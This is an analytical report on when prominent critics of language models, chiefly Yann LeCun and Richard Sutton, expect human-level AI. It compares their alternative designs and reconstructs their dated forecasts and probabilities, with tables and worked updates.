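# When critics of language models expect their own designs to reach human-level AI

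## The critics, the designs they propose and what a timeline claims

The best-known AI products of the 2020s are chatbots and agents built on language models, which are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Some prominent researchers think this line of work will never produce AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. This report focuses on four of them. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, and now chairs a startup called AMI Labs. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 award for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. François Chollet wrote the Keras software library and created the ARC benchmark, whose puzzles test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Jeff Hawkins works on a theory of the brain's cortex and on software that copies it. Each expects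 his own design to succeed where he thinks language models will fail.

People with these doubts often don't think human-level AI is a long way off. Asked whether today's models will get to human-level intelligence, LeCun answers "Absolutely no" in *AI for the Real World*, an interview published by an investor in his company. But *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) records him as having no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He expresses both views in his lecture slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), where he writes that machines will eventually surpass humans and that anyone interested in human-level AI should stay away from language models. Some critics go further and expect human-level AI within ten or twenty years. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, put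 the timelines of both industry leaders and traditional sceptics at three to twenty years.

### From doubt to low risk

Doubt about language models often serves as a reason not to worry about advanced AI. The argument has three steps:

1. Language models cannot get to human-level AI.
2. So human-level AI is far off.
3. So the risk from it is low.

LeCun has made a similar argument. According to Longterm Wiki's *Meta's Yann LeCun Says Worries About AI's Existential Threat Are 'Complete B.S.'*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, he dismissed the threat, arguing that current language models lack fundamental capabilities.

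The second step does not follow from the first. Let L be the date at which language models would reach human-level AI and S the date at which the fastest other design would. Human-level AI then arrives at min(L, S), the earlier of the two dates. A sound case against language models changes L to "never" but does not change S. To conclude that human-level AI is far off, one also has to claim that every other route is slow, and that claim needs its own evidence.

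Some evidence could support a distant date. New ideas in AI can take a long time to turn into working products. LeCun, talking to Manyika, says five to thirty years and counts deep learning as an example. The rival designs are young, and some exist mainly on paper. This argument is respectable and may be right, but it now depends on the view that research on new designs moves slowly, not on the flaws of language models. That view is awkward for a critic who thinks his own design could be ready in a decade.

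The third step is also doubtful, because extra years help only if somebody uses them, and a later design could be harder to control than a language model.

### Where a language model ends

"Human-level AI" here means AI that can learn and do what people can across most kinds of task. This report uses it instead of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, except where a source uses that term. LeCun objects to the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialized. A $30 gadget can beat people at chess, for example. A "successor design" is a system a critic proposes in place of language models.

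The boundary between the last two is not sharp. LeCun says a pure language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. He no longer counts a system as pure if it generates many candidate answers and uses a second network to pick the best, though he considers this kind of search very primitive. Such systems still count as language models by the definition above, because they use one as their base. A criticism that is correct about pure language models can therefore be wrong about the products.

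Sutton faces a similar question in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel proposes a compromise in which the language model supplies a sensible starting point and is then trained further on experience. Sutton rejects this, granting that starting from human knowledge need not be a bad idea in principle but saying that it has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into that approach and methods that scale better overtake them. He bases this on the history of the field and admits that he is speculating about the cause. If the compromise works, people will argue over whether it vindicates him or the companies he criticizes.

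### Four designs

LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. He doubts that text can teach one. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. Video is the obvious substitute, but nobody can predict every pixel of it. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, for example, you know it will fall but not which way. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, therefore converts its input into an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and learns to predict the next description from the current one. To act, the system uses the world model to search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome meets the goal.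 A persistent problem is "collapse", in which the network gives every input the same description, which makes prediction trivial.

Sutton objects that a language model learns what a person would say, not what would happen in the world as a result of an action. He says it has no goal in the world and does not change when something unexpected happens. He would instead start with a lifelong stream of sensation, action and reward. In a lecture at MIT, he argued that the world is too big for designers to supply the right abstractions in advance, so the agent has to become more complex while it runs (The Tech, 2026). His design is called OaK, for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, and the knowledge is about what happens when the agent follows it. A talk outline from MIT CSAIL lists five steps in the cycle: create a new feature, pose the subproblem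 of achieving it, learn to solve that subproblem, learn a model of what the solution does, and plan with the model. For example, a robot that had learned to notice open doors would practise opening doors, learn what happens when it does, and then use "open the door" as a single step in longer plans.

Chollet wants machines that work out a rule from a handful of examples. In a typical ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the transformation that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Program synthesis searches for a short program that explains all the examples, but the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length that blind search soon becomes impractical. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, argued that deep learning alone is not enough and should be combined with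 program synthesis. A neural network can guide the search, which can then produce a program to check against the examples. The pair then founded a company, Ndea, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its first focus would be "deep learning-guided program synthesis".

Hawkins theorizes that the cortex consists of many copies of one unit, the cortical column, and that each column learns models of whole objects by moving a sensor over them and recording what it finds at each location. In his view, current AI lacks fast continual learning, knowledge that comes from moving and sensing, and structured models that generalize. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which Hawkins co-authored, tested the first software of this kind, called Monty, on a standard set of household objects. Monty had to identify the object it was touching or viewing and the object's orientation,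 and several of its modules could vote to reach an answer faster. The paper reports rapid learning from little data and calls the system "nascent". Recognizing objects and their orientation is far from human-level AI, and the tests did not cover the theory's claim that the same mechanism handles mathematics and social ideas.

These critics disagree with each other nearly as much as with the language model companies. In his slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, which is most of Sutton's work, except for repairs when a plan fails. But they share the idea of planning with a learned model of the world.

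### What stays the same underneath

A critic can reject language models without rejecting gradient descent, the method used to train them. In gradient descent, a training program measures the error in a network's output, calculates which way to move each of the network's internal weights to reduce that error, moves each weight a little in that direction, and repeats the process.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, among them perception, the world model and an actor that proposes actions. The design assumes that each module is differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate gradients through it, which show how to adjust a value to reduce an error or cost. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, and planning uses them to adjust the proposed actions until the predicted cost is low.

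Sutton keeps the networks but wants to overhaul how they learn. According to the NeurIPS abstract for *The Oak Architecture*, every learned weight in OaK has its own step size, which sets how far a correction moves it, and the agent learns the step sizes too. Every part of the system keeps learning for as long as it runs, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. When Sutton launched a startup, Oak Lab, in 2026, he called existing deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asked for a thorough reworking, as The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reported. OaK can fairly be classed as deep learning, though much less clearly than JEPA.

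Chollet seems to be moving away from neural networks trained by gradient descent. The 2025 plan used a neural network to guide the search. An automated summary of a later podcast, on the site Summify, describes a design in which concise symbolic models replace the networks and a method called "symbolic descent" replaces gradient descent. An automated summary that misspells the company's name is weak evidence, so the change is only probable. Hawkins gave up that approach long ago, or never used it. His system, Monty, learns by association, linking features to the places where it meets them, and each update changes only a small part of what it has learned.

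So at least one of the four designs, and arguably two, would be a new kind of deep learning system. Some of today's chips, software and safety research might carry over to such systems, but it is harder to see how they would carry over to Monty.

### What a timeline contains

A timeline is a statement of when something will exist. A complete one has an event, a date, a probability that the event happens by that date, and any condition it depends on. Forecasters often give a median date, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A conditional forecast holds only if something else happens first, as in "if everything goes well".

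The event a timeline predicts is harder to define than it seems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. That makes eight possible targets, and a system might reach one years before another. The paper quotes a definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that covers "pretty much any cognitive task", and interprets it as leaving out physical skills such as locomotion. LeCun complains in his slides that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear the dinner table, but under a purely cognitive definition, failing to clear the table would not count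 against it.

The critics' targets also vary. LeCun uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, and says it need not be human-level. Sutton told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. A date for either of these is not a date for human-level AI, even if the person giving it thinks the remaining gap is small.

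In an invented example, a researcher tells a journalist in June 2026, "With our approach we'll have human-level AI in five to ten years." Counting from the interview, that gives 2031 to 2036. If she says the same thing in 2029, the window moves by three years, perhaps without her noticing. She hasn't said whether a laboratory prototype would count, or whether the AI must be able to do manual tasks. She has given no probability, so the range could be one she considers 90% likely to be right, or the period in which she hopes to succeed. By "with our approach", she may also mean that the forecast holds only if that approach is used.

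Whether her forecast assumes that her approach works can matter most. Suppose she thinks the approach has a 20% chance of working as planned, and that human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2036 if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. A colleague who says the same thing but means it unconditionally might put the probability at 90%, and the journalist would print the same quotation for both.

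The first step in judging real forecasts of this kind is therefore to collect them in their original wording, with the date each was made. The next is to put them on a common scale, compare the critics' earlier predictions with what happened, and allow for the reasons people who build a new design might expect it to reach human-level AI soon. One can then return to the three-step argument and ask what doubt about language models implies for risk.

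## What Yann LeCun has forecast, and when he said it

LeCun has said many times since 2017 when he expects human-level AI, and press reports of his answers range from three years to several decades. Much of that range comes from reports giving dates for different milestones. He gives separate dates for a new approach replacing language models and for human-level AI, and he expects animal-level ability between the two. He also attaches conditions, which headlines tend to omit. His forecast for human-level AI has changed, but less than the headlines suggest.

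### From "decades" to "not in the next 5 years"

In April 2017, the Wall Street Journal reported that LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, thought machines that match human intelligence were still decades away (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). If "decades" means at least two, he expected them in 2037 or later.

In 2022 LeCun set out his design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, but gave no date for it. In an interview about the paper, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared the paper to saying that we need to build rockets and giving the basic principles but not the details. He had explained in a post that May that he would not name a date because human-level AI needs new concepts and nobody knows how many, so nobody can predict how long it will take.

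That argument still applies to the numbers he has given since, because he did not base any of them on a count of the missing concepts. In 2024 he was still warning about problems that researchers had not yet run into.

By late 2023 other people were predicting human-level AI much sooner than before. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had predicted that AI would match human intelligence within five years. LeCun had said it would not happen any time soon, and he explained on LinkedIn that he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to DailyAI's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). This rules out a date before the end of 2028 but is consistent with expecting human-level AI in 2030 or in 2080. LeCun added that "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI would come first.

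### Three answers in 2024

LeCun's best-known long forecast is that AGI will take "at least a decade and probably much more". He made it on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, 7 March 2024), when Fridman asked why he thought AGI was not coming soon. Counting from the interview, the earliest date is 2034. LeCun said a machine would have to learn from video how the world works, remember a great deal, reason and plan at several levels of detail, and adapt to many different situations, as a human brain can. He thought researchers would achieve each of these, and his estimate, which he gave without conditions, was for getting all of them to work together in one system.

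In the same conversation, he also forecast that computing hardware might match the power of the human brain "in the next couple of decades". He estimated that this would take 100,000 to a million of the graphics chips used for AI. At half a kilowatt to a kilowatt each, they would draw between 50 megawatts and a gigawatt, while a brain runs on about 25 watts. He seems to have meant this as a limit on how widely people could use such a system, since he brought up new hardware as a way to make it "ubiquitous". He also expected millions of humanoid robots eventually but "not soon", and thought the next decade would be interesting for robotics.

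Three weeks later he was less definite. On 28 March, in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) put human-level AI "years to decades" away, with cat-level and dog-level AI on the way there. "Years" could mean fewer than ten, which he had ruled out in the podcast answer. On another slide he predicts that AI assistants will handle all our dealings with the digital world "in the near future", and says that this requires machines with human-level intelligence. Taken literally, this puts human-level AI in the near future too, though he may have been thinking of assistants that start out weaker and improve.

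Later that year, in a talk about world models, LeCun said it would take years to get everything in his plan to work, "if not a decade". The press reported this as human-level AI in about ten years. That is a fair reading, because the plan is for a system with human-level abilities, which is close to what he had described to Fridman. But in March he had said the work would take at least a decade, and now a decade sounded like the maximum, or close to it.

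### Best cases and short dates

LeCun gave a figure of five to ten years for reaching human-level AI if everything goes great, all the plans succeed and no unexpected obstacle turns up. He then said that this was almost certainly not going to happen. People often quote the "five to ten years", which is misleading without the rest of what he said. The remark probably comes from his interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, which BestHub's *Yann LeCun Discusses AI, Self‑Supervised Learning, and the Future of AGI* summarizes. People were quoting it by 2025.

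Because LeCun dismissed his own condition, the forecast is weak evidence of when he expects human-level AI. It does imply that he thinks reaching it would take at least five years, even with perfect luck.

He gave a similar best case in a talk at the CES technology show, probably in January 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had said AGI was thousands of days away. LeCun agreed and asked how many thousands, according to ETCentric's *CES*. If Meta's plan succeeded without obstacles, he said, "I don't see this happening for five to six years." That makes 2030 or 2031 the earliest date. Two thousand days is about five and a half years, so LeCun's best case was about as early as the low end of Altman's range. They disagreed less about how early human-level AI could come than about what to build and how likely the best case was.

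His next forecast came in early 2025, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. In a session the Forum has transcribed, he predicted that a new approach to AI would replace the current one in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. That could happen long before anybody had human-level AI, because researchers and companies would only need to find that a young alternative was better to build on.

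That March, LeCun made two forecasts in a talk at Nvidia's annual conference. According to the article *Meta's AI Boss Just Called LLMs 'Simplistic'*, he expected a "good handle" on advanced machine intelligence, his term for what he is trying to build, within three to five years, "at least at a small scale". He thought human-level AI might follow within a decade or so. He also warned that people in AI have a history of being too optimistic.

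National Technology News covered the same talk under a very different headline, *Meta chief AI scientist claims AGI will be viable in 3-5 years*. The reporter seems to have taken the date for a small working version and applied it to AGI, perhaps because LeCun had just said that he preferred "advanced machine intelligence" to "AGI". A reader who saw this after the Fridman interview would wrongly think that LeCun had cut his forecast from more than ten years to as few as three.

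### AMI Labs and the forecasts of 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after twelve years. TechTalks' *What is next for Yann LeCun after his departure from Meta?* (2025) quoted his LinkedIn post, in which he wrote that he was founding a company "to bring about the next big revolution in AI". He wanted systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan complicated sequences of actions. The quoted passage contains no date and does not mention human-level AI.

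FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* describes what followed. LeCun incorporated AMI Labs in Paris in December. According to early reports, the company was seeking $500 million, but in March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive. In August LeCun also became a partner at an investment firm, 224 Ventures, while remaining AMI's executive chairman.

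The company's plans are more modest than its founder's long-term aims. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told his interviewer that AMI is building general models for running physical things, such as a factory, a jet engine or a chemical process. FutureSearch lists three statements about timing:

- When the company launched, LeCun told Wired that it would release its first models "quickly".
- He has also indicated that there might be no product for about five years.
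- In July 2026 he told the BBC that AMI would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial use in 2027.

The last two are consistent only if the first industrial users are partners running trials. By August the company had published theoretical papers but no model that outsiders could download.

Meeting the 2027 target would be some evidence that the new approach works at small scale, which LeCun had predicted for 2028 to 2030. It would not bring human-level AI, or even animal-level AI. A model that predicts how a chemical plant will respond to a change in temperature could be valuable even if it could predict nothing else.

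His most useful recent forecast comes from a lecture on 1 April 2026, weeks after the funding round. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him on the next five years: "At the very best, we might be convinced that we're on a good path". He said we would not have reached human intelligence by then, and he expected it to take a while and to be "almost certainly much harder than we think", as AI has been for seventy years.

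LeCun had just raised a billion dollars and had good reasons to promise quick results, but he promised less than he had at CES. That makes his forecast more believable, though modest promises also help a company that wants years to do research before anyone judges it.

LeCun is also said to have warned, even more strongly, that many people have claimed to have the solution to AGI, that all of them were wrong, and that listeners should not believe the next person who claims it, including him. Someone who could not find the interview again paraphrased this from memory, so it is not reliable enough to quote as his. His lecture at Brown supports a milder version, that people in AI have always underestimated the difficulty and that he expects to be no exception.

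His other statements in 2026 are less specific about human-level AI. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that AGI was years away, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). In the New York Times interview excerpted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), he argued that the industry would reach a dead end after spending years and hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought more creative Chinese companies might be the first to build machines as smart as people.

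In June he said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices or cut costs, or there would be "a big bubble explosion", according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). This financial prediction is separate from his prediction that a new approach will take over, since either could happen without the other. Investors could lose a lot of money on language models that people keep using, as railway investors once did on lines that kept running.

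LeCun appeared at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, and said that month that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes his aim as AI that understands the physical world the way a child or an animal does.

### His objection to the term AGI

LeCun objects to the term "AGI", which affects what his dates mean. His first objection is that human intelligence is too specialized to call general. He repeated it in a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He said there that he and his colleagues at Meta used "AMI" instead, pronounced like the French word for friend. The startup took the same name. By 2026 he preferred "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", because he thinks intelligence is best shown by solving problems one hasn't been trained to solve.

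He also thinks intelligence has too many dimensions to put on a single scale. He told Fridman that orangutans are smarter than people at some of the things they do to survive in a forest. In his Harvard slides, he answered the question "What is AGI?" with "There is no such thing", but on the same slide he restated his view that machines will eventually surpass us.

This is hard to reconcile with his habit of talking about cat-level, dog-level and human-level AI. If intelligence doesn't fit on one scale, it is unclear what makes a machine "cat-level". A chatbot, for example, can explain tax law but cannot jump onto a shelf. His answer to Fridman suggests he means a system with all the characteristics of human-level intelligence, in a weaker form. It would have a world model, memory and planning, and would use them about as well as a cat does. By that definition, a language model that wins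 mathematics prizes might still not qualify for any of these levels.

LeCun's third objection is that AGI sounds like an event. He expects gradual progress, not a day when someone finds the secret and turns on the machine. Any single date for human-level AI then depends on the threshold chosen, and two people watching the same machines improve could pick dates years apart. LeCun would probably pick a late one, because his examples of what is missing are so often physical, such as clearing the dinner table or learning to drive in about twenty hours, as a seventeen-year-old can.

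### Which changes of mind are real

The table sorts the main forecasts by event and converts them to calendar years.

| Event | When he said it | Forecast | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New approach works at small scale | March 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| New approach replaces the current one | Early 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Animal-level AI | 2023 and 2024 | Before human-level AI | None given |
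| Human-level AI | April 2017 | Decades | 2037 or later |
| Human-level AI | December 2023 | Clearly not in five years | After 2028 |
| Human-level AI | 7 March 2024 | At least a decade, probably much more | 2034 at the earliest |
| Human-level AI | 28 March 2024 | Years to decades | Open |
| Human-level AI | Later in 2024 | Years, if not a decade | By about 2034 |
| Human-level AI, best case | By 2025 | Five to ten years | About 2030–2035 |
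| Human-level AI, best case | January 2025 (probably) | Not for five to six years | 2030–2031 at the earliest |
| Human-level AI | March 2025 | Perhaps within a decade or so | About 2035 |
| Human-level AI, best case | April 2026 | On a good path within five years, but not there | After April 2031 |

LeCun's forecasts of three to five years were for a new approach, and his forecasts of more than a decade were for human-level AI, so the largest apparent change in his forecasts was not a change of mind. "Five to ten years" and "at least a decade and probably much more" are also consistent, because the first was a best case he did not expect and the second was what he expected.

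LeCun's forecast went from "decades" in 2017 to "a decade or so" in 2025, but he didn't say how many decades he meant in 2017. If he meant two, the expected date moved only from 2037 to about 2035, and the apparent fall mostly reflects the passing of time. The date moved much more if he had three or four in mind.

LeCun's forecast for a complete system got shorter during 2024. In March he gave a decade as the minimum. By the end of the year he put it near the maximum, and in March 2025 he still thought a decade or so might be enough. Some of this may be loose wording, since he gave two answers three weeks apart in March 2024 that disagreed about whether less than a decade was possible. But both later answers are on the short side, so he probably did become more hopeful.

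The second change, unlike the first, moved LeCun's forecast later. In January 2025, his best case was human-level AI in 2030 or 2031. Fifteen months later, his best case for April 2031 was being convinced of a good path to it. If finishing the job took another five years, the best case would be 2036. The five years are an assumption, but any plausible figure would push the date back by more than the fifteen months that had passed. He left Meta and its resources in between, which may partly explain the change.

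He has also changed his mind about what language models can do. In the Harvard slides he listed mathematics and reasoning among the things they were not good for. In his 2026 interview with the AMI investor, he said he does believe in them for coding and mathematics, because much of the reasoning in those two subjects consists of manipulating symbols. He treated this as an exception to his view and did not move his forecast for human-level AI any earlier. That follows from his theory that the bottleneck is learning how the physical world works, so further successes in mathematics or programming are unlikely to change his dates.

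The prediction that a new approach will take over is easier to check, but people could still argue about whether it came true. LeBrun told TechCrunch in July 2026 that world models complement language models and don't replace them, according to FutureSearch. LeCun expects language to survive as "an interface to a system that thinks", and at Harvard he described systems that would plan in abstract terms and then use a language model to put the plan into words. If such a product is popular in 2030, he could say that the language model has lost its central role, while a language model company could say that it has only added a planner.

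LeCun gave no probabilities for these forecasts. The closest to a central estimate is the "decade or so" of March 2025, which he offered only as a possibility. Treating 2035 as his median date would be more precise than anything he has said, and the lecture at Brown suggests he would now choose a later year.

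## What Richard Sutton has forecast since 2015

Unlike LeCun, Sutton has attached probabilities to his dates since about 2015, which makes his forecasts much easier to compare and update. For eleven years he has given a 50% chance that the breakthrough he has in mind will come by 2040. Over the same period, his figure for 2030 fell from 25% to 10%, and we can calculate how much of that fall the passing of time can explain. He has also joined or started several projects with their own targets, which readers can easily mistake for his forecast.

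### The slides

The earliest version is in a set of slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Sutton, in *Creating Human-level AI*, asks when somebody will first create it. He answers that no one knows, and then makes "an educated guess":

- 25% chance by 2030
- 50% chance by 2040
- 10% chance never

The slides have no date or event name, but they are probably from January 2015. Sutton writes that deep learning has done remarkably well in competitions for the last two or three years, and he dates its success in recognizing objects to 2012. His chart of Go programs runs to 2014. He also projects that a computer will be world champion at Go in 2025. He is unlikely to have written that after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

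The 10% Sutton gives to "never" is mostly the chance of a catastrophe, and almost none of it is for the possibility that the problem is too hard. On an earlier slide, he puts the chance that AI eventually happens at 90%, and the only obstacle he names is that we might destroy ourselves first. If we don't, he thinks no one can stop it, because the economic incentives are too strong and too many people are pursuing AI.

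His forecast covers every route to human-level AI, including ones he doesn't favour. He lists brain emulation, genetic algorithms and several others. His own plan at the time was to have robots generate huge amounts of experience for reinforcement learning, and he wrote that if this worked, "we may have all the general principles we need". His 25% already allows for the chance that this plan fails, unlike LeCun's best cases, which assume that LeCun's own plan succeeds.

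Just after giving these numbers, Sutton shows a chart of the computing power that $1,000 buys, which doubles every 18 months. Cheaper computing seems to be his main reason for expecting AI within a few decades, but the slides don't show how he got from this trend to his numbers, such as a 25% chance by 2030.

Sutton has an unusual definition of creating human-level AI, which is that people understand the principles of intelligence "well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves". If a company trained a system that could do everything a person can but didn't know how it worked, that would arguably not count. Machines with human abilities could therefore arrive before the event he is forecasting.

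### The same numbers, seven years later

In a talk at the University of Alberta in the summer of 2022, Sutton put the chance of someone creating an AI "not unlike human beings by 2030" at about one in four, and he expected it to rise steeply with every year after that because computing keeps getting cheaper. Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific adviser, reported the forecast in *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022).

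Sutton's 25% was a more optimistic forecast in 2022 than in 2015, because about half of the time to 2030 had passed. If the 25 percentage points had been spread evenly over the fifteen years, 12.5 would have applied to the first half. Once that half had passed without human-level AI, the chance of reaching it by 2030 would have been 12.5 out of the remaining 87.5, or about 14%. Either Sutton had become more hopeful or he was repeating his earlier number without adjusting it.

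He gave the forecast again in a podcast interview, for which only second-hand summaries were available. DataFunTalk's undated *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning* repeats the 25% for 2030 and the 50% for 2040, but as the odds that people will understand the fundamentals of intelligence. It adds that practical results, such as aids to memory and changes in education, might still be decades away. The blog yfgit2012 reported the 25% in November 2024, apparently from the same interview. By then the forecast was only about understanding intelligence and did not mention building anything.

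In an earlier keynote, in 2022, Sutton described the goal as understanding intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence, according to Amii. That goal is more demanding than the one in the slides, though he gave no probability of achieving it.

### Shanghai, July 2026

Sutton spoke several times at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his speech on 17 July, he called machines' skilful use of language a scientific breakthrough but said he didn't think the science of intelligence was advancing quickly. He argued that current models mostly draw on human knowledge and return it to us, and can't discover knowledge of their own. Sina Finance's *萨顿：现在的 AI 还不算真智能（超冷静发言）* (2026) reprints part of the speech.

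Two days later, someone in the audience asked Sutton when the "era of experience", his name for a period in which AI learns mainly from its own experience, would have its ChatGPT moment. He said nobody could answer that accurately. He then gave what he called his standard forecast, a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026) reported the exchange in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* for the business news outlet Yicai.

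Hu Hanyan (胡含嫣, 2026), reporting on the same forum in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, wrote that Sutton admitted OaK could not be built straight away and that AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years. Hu's paraphrase fits Sutton's probabilities well. Linear interpolation between his two figures gives roughly 15% by 2031 and 35% by 2036, and 2046 is after his median date. A headline that quoted only "five years" would give a date that Sutton thinks is probably too early.

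That afternoon he told reporters that the median estimate for general intelligence was 2040, and that it could come ten years earlier or twenty years later. In Yicai's transcript of the interview, he attributes the 2040 estimate to the industry, but this may be a translation error, since 2040 is also his own median. The transcript also quotes him as saying that a brain needs about 60 watts, three times the figure his company uses.

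All of these are Chinese versions of remarks made in English, so the exact wording of his forecast is uncertain. The numbers are less likely to be wrong than the description of what he is forecasting. "Understand intelligence deeply" could be a translator's version of the definition in the slides, or it could describe something easier to achieve, because people can understand how a thing works well before they can build it. One of Sutton's comparisons on the slides is the splitting of the atom in 1938, seven years before the first atomic bomb. If he now means understanding alone, the chance he gives human-level AI by 2030 is at most 10% and may be lower. But he calls the forecast his standard one, which suggests he sees it as the same forecast he has always given.

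### How much of the change is just time passing

A forecast that gives an event some probability of happening in the near future has to change if that period passes without the event. Suppose that the 2015 and 2026 forecasts are about the same event, that it had not happened by the middle of 2026, and that Sutton's 25% was spread evenly from the start of 2015 to the start of 2030.

That is 25 points over 15 years, or about 1.67 points a year. By mid-2026, eleven and a half of those years had passed, which removes 19.2 points and leaves 5.8. The points for later periods and for "never" don't change, so the remaining possibilities add up to 80.8 points. Dividing each of them by 80.8 makes them add up to 100% again.

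| When it happens | 2015 forecast | Points left in mid-2026 | Updated chance | What he said in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% | 5.8 | 7.2% | 10% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 25% | 25 | 30.9% | 40% |
| After 2040 | 40% | 40 | 49.5% | 50%, including "never" |
| Never | 10% | 10 | 12.4% | Included above |
| Total | 100% | 80.8 | 100% | 100% |

The fall in Sutton's forecast for 2030 from 25% to 10% is therefore about what the passing of time alone would produce. If anything, 10% is a little high, so he probably hasn't become much more pessimistic.

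Sutton's probability for human-level AI by 2040 should also have fallen, to 38% (7.2% plus 30.9%), but he kept it at 50%. If the old forecast's rate of 2.5 points a year in the 2030s continues through the 2040s, the updated median is about 2044. His median of 2040 is therefore about four years earlier than his old forecast implies.

The even spread is the easiest assumption to question, because Sutton thinks the chance rises each year as computing gets cheaper. If the yearly chance had risen steadily from zero in 2015, about 10.3 percentage points would be left before 2030. The updated chances would be 12% by 2030 and 41% by 2040, so his 10% for 2030 lies between the results of the two versions.

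No choice of spread can explain both of his new numbers. A chance of exactly 10% by 2030 requires 8.3 points to be left for the period up to 2030, out of a remaining total of 83.3. The chance by 2040 is then 33.3 out of 83.3, or 40%. Even if he no longer thought "never" was possible, it would be only about 45%. To reach 50%, he must have changed his mind, forecast a different event, or preferred a round number.

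Other assumptions matter less, or affect the result in a predictable direction:

- If the slides are a year older or younger than January 2015, the updated chance for 2030 changes by less than a percentage point.
- If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the updated chances are about 9% by 2030 and 39% by 2040.
- If the 2026 event is easier than the 2015 one, he has become less optimistic than the table suggests, because he would be giving similar odds on a lower bar.
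- If somebody had already created human-level AI by mid-2026, the whole calculation would fail. By Sutton's definition nobody had, since people did not understand intelligence well enough to design it.

The calculation also ignores everything that has happened since 2015 except that human-level AI hasn't arrived. Sutton told reporters in Shanghai that the previous eight years had disappointed him, because the industry turned to human data after programs like AlphaZero had shown how much a machine can learn from its own simulated games. He saw the recent interest in agents as a chance to return to learning from experience. The disappointment should make his forecast later and the return to experience should make it earlier, but he didn't say how he weighed the two.

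Sutton seems to have been more hopeful in 2022 than his 2015 forecast implied, and a little less hopeful by 2026. If he put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 25% in the summer of 2022, four years without it would lower that to about 13%, slightly above the 10% he gave. If the podcast interview took place as late as November 2024, the same calculation gives 18%, and 10% would be a real drop. But the numbers would look the same if he updated them only occasionally.

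At most, this record shows that Sutton's forecasts have moved slightly towards earlier dates. It can be explained nearly as well by him repeating "50% by 2040", which is easy to remember and which he has been saying for eleven years.

### The Alberta Plan

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) call the research programme behind OaK "a plan for the next 5–10 years", which would end between 2027 and 2032. They don't give dates for any of its twelve steps.

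The first six steps rework the basic methods of reinforcement learning so that an agent can keep learning indefinitely. The next three add planning with a learned model and include a first complete prototype that they expect to be "perhaps not all that impressive". In step ten the agent starts setting its own subtasks and planning with the skills it learns from them. Step eleven is Oak, as they spelled it then, which adds a way to judge which features and skills have been useful and replace the rest. The last step is an agent that improves the decisions of another agent or a person.

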